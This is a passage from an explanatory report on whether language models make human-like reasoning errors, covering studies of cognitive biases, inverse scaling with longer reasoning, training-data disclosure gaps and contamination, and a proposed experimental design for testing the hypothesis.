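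### Judgments that no program can check

Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, tested whether reasoning reduces bias in decisions such as whether a manager should continue a struggling project. A program cannot check these decisions the way it can check an answer about cards. The study used 30 short workplace scenarios, five for each of six biases. Each scenario had a plain version and one with an added feature that should not matter, such as an irrelevant number.

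Seven models answered on scales with 7 or 11 options, ten times for each version and setting, making 12,350 calls in total. The bias score is the average shift between the two versions divided by the length of the scale, so a shift of one step in the human direction on an 11-option scale scores +0.1.

Kraishan set limits of up to 8,192 tokens on the models' thinking, but also recorded how many tokens they actually used on average:

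| Limit on thinking | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Thinking still produced reasoning when their thinking limit was set to zero, so Kraishan excluded those results and compared the two models with related non-reasoning models.

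The reasoning models were not less biased than their counterparts. The average size of their bias, in either direction, was 0.031 higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .157). The 95% interval runs from −0.010 to +0.074, so a large reduction is unlikely on these scenarios. No model reliably became less biased as it used more thinking tokens.

This comparison mixes the effect of reasoning training with the effect of turning thinking on. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, it compared the same model with thinking on and off, so any benefit from reasoning training would have been present in both conditions. Only the DeepSeek and Qwen comparisons involve differently trained models. The reasoning models' bias was higher by 0.026 for DeepSeek and 0.015 for Qwen, and neither difference was statistically significant.

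The direction of the biases was more surprising:

| Bias | Average score | p, corrected for six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | .037 |
| Framing | −0.336 | .010 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | .197 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | .227 |
| Loss aversion | −0.586 | .256 |
| Availability | −0.035 | .256 |

Escalation of commitment means putting more into a failing project because of what one has already spent. Loss aversion means weighing losses more heavily than equal gains, and availability means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind.

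Only the anchoring effect was in the human direction. The framing effect was reliably in the opposite direction. Escalation, confirmation bias and loss aversion also went against the human direction in all seven models, but none of these three effects reached significance. With only five scenarios per bias, a couple of unusual ones can change the result. For loss aversion, the 95% interval runs from −0.914 to +0.031.

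### Why a reversed bias is still a bias

People tend to prefer a sure thing when outcomes are described as gains and a gamble when the same outcomes are described as losses. A model with the reverse bias would lean toward the gamble for gains and the sure thing for losses. That is evidence against the claim that models become more human-like, but it is still irrational, because rewording the question can change the model's advice. A consistent model would give the same answer to both wordings and have a bias score of zero.

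Kraishan notes that Knipper and colleagues found two reasoning models more resistant to framing, but that a reversed bias could look like resistance in a test that measures only the human pattern. More thinking moved the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1 slightly further from the human direction without making their answers more consistent.

Loss aversion may be an exception. Kraishan points out that someone who maximized expected winnings could produce the reversed score on these choices. If so, the two versions of each scenario differed in a way that should affect a rational choice, and zero was the wrong benchmark for rationality.

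The reversed framing effect may also depend on the scenarios. Jev nearly always chose the safe option, but in a classic problem, describing outcomes as losses raised the probability it gave to the risky option by 34 percentage points, as it would for people. In an edited problem, the same change lowered that probability by 11 points. Because the effect can change direction between problems, five scenarios are too few to show how framing generally affects a model.

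Anchoring is more consistent across studies, although its size varies. Imperatrice and colleagues told Jev the sum of two dice before asking it to sentence a shoplifter. Raising the sum from 3 to 9 lengthened the sentence by 0.3 months, compared with 2.5 months for legal professionals in an earlier experiment. In Kraishan's study, telling models to restate every number in the prompt reduced anchoring in all five scenarios, but only by 0.015 on average (p = .057).

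Kraishan's models were not the strongest available, and none averaged more than about 3,400 tokens of thinking on any scenario. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested stronger models on questions about invented worlds, which the models had to answer by searching a small set of documents. Moving a document that supported the wrong answer to the top of the results raised the rate of that answer by 26 points for Claude Opus 5 and 45.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. When the models received all the evidence in full, its order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten.

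Two leading models can respond very differently to the same kind of pressure. With the misleading document on top, Claude Opus 5 gave the wrong answer only when it stopped before opening the document that supported the right one. It never gave the wrong answer in the 58 trials where it opened that document, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 69% of trials even after opening it. A user's wrong guess also reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 42 points, but did not reduce Claude Opus 5's.

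### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Longer reasoning can even introduce errors. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* gave models trivial questions surrounded by irrelevant details. One prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds some statements about probability, and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 got nearly all of these questions right without reasoning, but only about 85% to 90% with long reasoning. OpenAI's o3 stayed fairly stable when the researchers varied its reasoning setting.

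When there were five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest. This doesn't prove that length caused the errors, because a model may also write more after its reasoning has gone wrong. The experiments that set the amount of reasoning in advance are better evidence of cause.

Another task asked models to predict students' grades. When Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on hours of study, which was the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. Giving it examples of students with their grades largely fixed this.

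Longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy on standard arithmetic tests, and it did little harm on the older tasks where larger models had done worse. But *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found that when the prompt included misleading passages, longer answers were less accurate on every test and model studied, which was not always true without those passages. Few of these errors look like classic human fallacies. For example, a nearby statement about probability can lead a model to miscount an apple and an orange, a mistake hardly anyone would make.

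Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, looked for closer parallels with people. They chose six tasks on which thinking in words makes people do worse and asked models to answer either directly or after written reasoning. The models did worse with reasoning on three of them:

- **Made-up grammars.** The models saw strings of letters built by hidden rules and judged whether a new string fit. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 87.5% to 64.4%. On a smaller set, the reasoning model o1-preview got 57.7%, compared with 94% for GPT-4o answering directly.
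- **Faces.** Every model tested did worse at matching photographs of the same person, although the drop was not significant for one of them.
- **Rules with exceptions.** GPT-4o needed 12.5 rounds of practice instead of 2.9 to learn the labels of ten vehicles. It kept applying a general rule that had exceptions, as people do when they try to explain the labels.

Written reasoning did not cause the same general harm on the other three tasks. People become worse at noticing that two statements conflict if they first try to explain how both could be true, but GPT-4o became much better at it when it reasoned in writing, rising from 53% to 94% on one set of problems. Reasoning made no significant difference on a task about tilting glasses of water, and it usually helped models choose the best of four apartments, probably because they could refer back to all the details while people had to remember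 them.

Liu and colleagues argue that reasoning hurts models when the cause of the human difficulty also applies to them. Faces, for example, are hard for both people and models to describe in words. The card problem is different because one sentence can describe a hand with an ace, a king and a jack but no queen. Written reasoning should therefore help if the model considers that hand, but the estimates from the study of 38 models suggest that this isn't guaranteed. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini committed almost none of the predicted fallacies, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, which can also reason before answering, committed many.

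## Why is the hypothesis hard to test when training details are undisclosed?

Testing whether size makes a model more prone to human-like fallacies requires comparing models that differ only in size. Outsiders can rarely do this with commercial models, because developers change many things between one model and the next and publish little about them.

### Six things that change together

At least six features of a model could affect how often it commits fallacies:

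- the number of parameters
- the amount and kind of text in pretraining
- instruction tuning
- training on human preferences
- reinforcement learning on checkable answers
- how long the model thinks before it answers

The six effects can run in opposite directions. Suppose greater size raises the fallacy rate from 20% to 30%, and training on checkable answers then halves it to 15%. Someone who compares only the old and new models will see a fall from 20% to 15% and may conclude that size reduces fallacies. Even if the six effects simply add up, separating them requires at least seven models with known differences.

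Several things changed at once in the training of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), it was OpenAI's largest training run so far and the first in which other models had a significant supervising role. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also mentions changes to the pretraining data and to how answers were graded during reinforcement learning. If Astra committed fewer card fallacies than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, an outsider could not tell which change was responsible. And if the supervising models graded answers, more feedback no longer means more human feedback, the subject of the 2023 hypothesis.

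### What developers disclose

OpenAI described GPT-3 in a long research paper, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) confirms little more than that GPT-4 learned to predict text from public and licensed data and then went through RLHF. OpenAI withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method, citing competition and safety. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) reports that the documentation for later models is scattered across system cards, launch posts and model pages. Such gaps make it easier to mislabel a model, as happened with text-davinci-003 in the first test.

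Other companies are often no more open. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for disclosing basic information about their models, such as size and architecture.

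Companies changed less than the drop in the average suggests, because the researchers made several indicators stricter in 2025 and added four companies that scored between 14 and 32. Without those four, the 2025 average would be about 49. But some companies did withdraw information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute in 2024 but not in 2025.

Since August 2026, the European Union has enforced a rule requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) introduced the form for this summary as a "common minimal baseline". The form gives only three choices for the amount of text: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the limits on detail protect trade secrets.

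OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the amount of training text in the form's highest range. OpenAI selected the same range for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and Anthropic selected it for Claude Opus 5 in July. That range includes both 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens, so the form can't be used to rank these models by amount of text. It also has no field for the number of parameters or the training compute.

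The summaries describe some of the kinds of text used, but not how much of each. OpenAI trained Astra partly on material from experienced professionals and partly on material generated by GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and more specialized models. The generated material may include examples of reasoning and of following instructions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) lists preference data from reinforcement learning among the text used for Claude Opus 5.

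The amount of training text written by other models matters because the hypothesis is about learning from people. Text written by an older model might pass on that model's fallacies, but it might teach the new model to avoid them if the developer keeps only answers that a program has verified. Without knowing how much of this text the developer used and how they filtered it, an outsider can't tell whether a newer model learned from more human reasoning or less.

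AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades the summaries from A+ to F. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* gives Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. By December 2026, the group had found 80 summaries and listed 46 other models that appeared to need one. Those 46 include GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS, all of which researchers have tested for biases or reasoning errors.

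System cards add little information about training. Astra's card describes training in a few general sentences. Anthropic describes the data for Claude Fable 5 as a "proprietary mix" of public, private and synthetic material. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) found no meaningful differences between the training section for the newer Claude models and earlier versions.

### Recalling the answer

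Even if developers fully disclosed a model's size and tuning, famous problems would be poor tests, because the training text probably contains both the problems and their solutions. Developers don't always keep tests out of the training data. OpenAI discovered that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and it had deliberately included some of the training questions from a set of school mathematics problems. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests whose results it reported.

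Recall can reverse a trend. Suppose a model recalls the published solution to a fraction m of the problems and commits fallacies at a rate f on the rest. Its measured fallacy rate is

(1 − m) × f

If f rises from 30% in an older model to 40% in a newer one while m rises from 10% to 50%, the measured rate falls from 27% to 20%, even though the newer model is more prone to fallacies on new problems.

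Altered problems, like the edited Linda-type problem that Jev always got wrong, can expose this. A more informative alteration would change which answer is right. For example, a tester could replace "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" with "bank teller or active in the feminist movement, or both". The longer option would then be at least as probable as "bank teller", because it includes every bank teller.

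| How the model answers | "And" version | "Or" version |
|---|---|---|
| Recites the famous solution | Bank teller (right) | Bank teller (wrong) |
| Judges by resemblance | Longer option (wrong) | Longer option (right) |
| Works out the probabilities | Bank teller (right) | Longer option (right) |

Either version alone would mix up two of these models, but the pair separates all three.

New problems can also end up in training data once they are published. Richardson and colleagues put examples of theirs online in June 2025, and OpenAI collected some of Astra's training data as late as August 2026. Outsiders can't easily check whether the data included a particular page. Most developers say they used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that they do not say which version, and that none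 names the individual websites it crawled.

### Models that change behind a fixed name

A commercial model can change while keeping its name. Koralus and Wang-Maścianica tested the default ChatGPT model in March 2023, but their paper gives no version number. OpenAI warns in the Astra system card that the scores listed there for older models may come from later versions of those models and may differ from the scores published at launch. The tests change too, and OpenAI advises against comparing most scores across system cards.

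If a researcher tests one model in spring and its successor in autumn, part of the difference may come from updates or from changes to the test. Using dated versions and running both models in the same week help, but only until the developer retires the old model, whereas a downloaded model stays the same.

### Harder problems among the remaining errors

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and those tend to be on the hardest problems. If each of those problems has one very tempting wrong answer, the share of errors that are fallacies will rise even if the model still makes mistakes in the same way.

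A hypothetical test has 80 ordinary problems and 20 trap problems. For both models below, 10% of the errors on ordinary problems and 80% of the errors on trap problems are human-like.

| | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on ordinary problems | 40 | 10 |
| Human-like among them | 4 | 1 |
| Errors on trap problems | 15 | 10 |
| Human-like among them | 12 | 8 |
| Fallacy share | 29% | 45% |

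The share rises because trap problems make up 27% of the weak model's errors but 50% of the strong model's. A researcher can check for this by calculating the share separately for each kind of problem.

This effect could explain much of the rise in fallacy share when GPT-3 and GPT-4 judged conclusions they were given, since the number of fallacies hardly changed. But it can't explain why the number of fallacies nearly doubled when the models produced their own conclusions. It is a weaker objection to the study of 38 models, where accuracy did not rise with a model's Arena rating, but higher-rated models could still have made their errors on different problems.

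### Error consistency

A partial remedy is to measure how often a model and people go wrong on the same problems, and to correct for the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance. The usual measure is called kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means both are right or both are wrong. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

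Suppose most people get 60 of 100 problems right, and so does a weak model. If their errors were unrelated, both would be right on 36% of problems (0.6 × 0.6) and both wrong on 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so the expected agreement is 52%. If they actually agree on 64%, then κ = (0.64 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.25. A strong model that gets 90 right might agree with people equally often:

| | Weak model | Strong model |
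|---|---|---|
| Errors on problems that people also miss | 22 of 40 | 7 of 10 |
| Observed agreement | 64% | 64% |
| Expected agreement | 52% | 58% |
| κ | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Highest possible κ | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The share of model errors that occur on problems people also miss rises from 55% to 70%, but κ falls. That fall is hard to interpret because the strong model makes fewer errors than the 40 that people make, which limits its κ to at most 0.29. κ works best for comparing models with similar accuracy.

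It also ignores which wrong answers the model and the humans gave. The same formula can be applied to those answers. On a multiple-choice problem with four wrong options, a model that picked among them at random would match the usual human error 25% of the time, so a match of 70% gives a κ of 0.60. With two wrong options, the expected match is 50%, and the same 70% gives a κ of 0.40. With one wrong option, every error matches and the formula becomes zero divided by zero, so such a problem can't show whether a model's errors are human-like. This version addresses the worry that a strong model's remaining errors are on problems with few possible wrong answers.

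### A test that could decide the matter

A proper test needs the training data and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model from different points in its training. Downloadable models often come without the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

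Some model families are much better suited to the test. EleutherAI's Pythia models, from 2023, range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and all were trained on the same text in the same order, so differences between them can't come from the data. But they are old and were trained on only about 300 billion tokens, so they may not be capable enough at the card problem to make the mistake people make. The Allen Institute has published versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 from after each stage of post-training. Apertus, Luciole and SmolLM3 are other candidates, since AIAL gives their data summaries some of its highest grades.

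The test could go as follows:

1. **Vary size alone.** Compare at least five sizes of one pretrained family. Two sizes could miss a rise followed by a fall.
2. **Vary one kind of training at a time.** Start from a single instruction-tuned checkpoint and make three copies. Train one on human preferences, one on checkable answers and one on more instruction examples, for the same number of steps. Repeat each with several random seeds, because the seed alone reversed one of OLMo's biases in the tuning swap.
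3. **Vary thinking time.** Give each finished model the same problems with no written reasoning, a short limit and a long one.
4. **Generate new problems.** The software that Richardson and colleagues used could do this, but the set should also include problems that ETR predicts people will get right. The researchers should keep all the problems offline until the test is over.
5. **Give people the same problems in the same words.** An answer then counts as human-like if many people actually gave it, whether or not ETR predicted it. The researchers should set the cutoff in advance.
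6. **Ask raters which answers they prefer.** This would show whether the people supplying the preferences favor the fallacy, which nobody has measured for the card problem.
7. **Publish all the counts.** For each model, these are correct answers, human-like fallacies, other errors and unreadable answers, broken down by problem.

Small problem sets also make the hypothesis hard to test. The 2023 study had 61 problems, but by the standard formula, a study needs about 1,100 per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the fallacy rate from 20% to 25%.

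Varying the pretraining text is harder. Itzhak and colleagues considered pretraining one model on several bodies of text and tuning each version identically, but called this costly and unrealistic, so they swapped the tuning data instead. A very small model might be enough, though, to test whether models can learn the fallacy from correct reasoning alone, as Koralus and Wang-Maścianica proposed. Researchers could train it on artificial text that contains only valid inferences and then give it the card problem. If it inferred the queen, that would show that a model can learn the fallacy this way.

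The results would bear on the two readings of the hypothesis like this:

| As size or training increases | "More human-like mistakes" | "Mistakes that are more human-like" |
|---|---|---|
| Rate and share both rise | Confirmed | Confirmed, if the share also rises within each kind of problem |
| Only the share rises | Refuted | Confirmed, on the same condition |
| Only the rate rises | Confirmed | Refuted |
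| Neither rises | Refuted | Refuted |

The effects of size and of each kind of training should be judged separately, because preference training might raise the fallacy rate while size lowers it. Finding no change in the rate would refute the hypothesis only if the study was large enough to rule out a meaningful rise. If the rate rose among small models and fell among large ones, the first reading would hold only up to a certain size.

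Open models are smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the answer might not apply to the larger models. But developers could run the same test on their own models without revealing trade secrets. In 2023, OpenAI gave multiple-choice exams to GPT-4 before and after RLHF and reported that the two versions did equally well on average, without disclosing the size of either. A similar comparison on newly generated card problems would show how RLHF affects how often a leading model commits fallacies.
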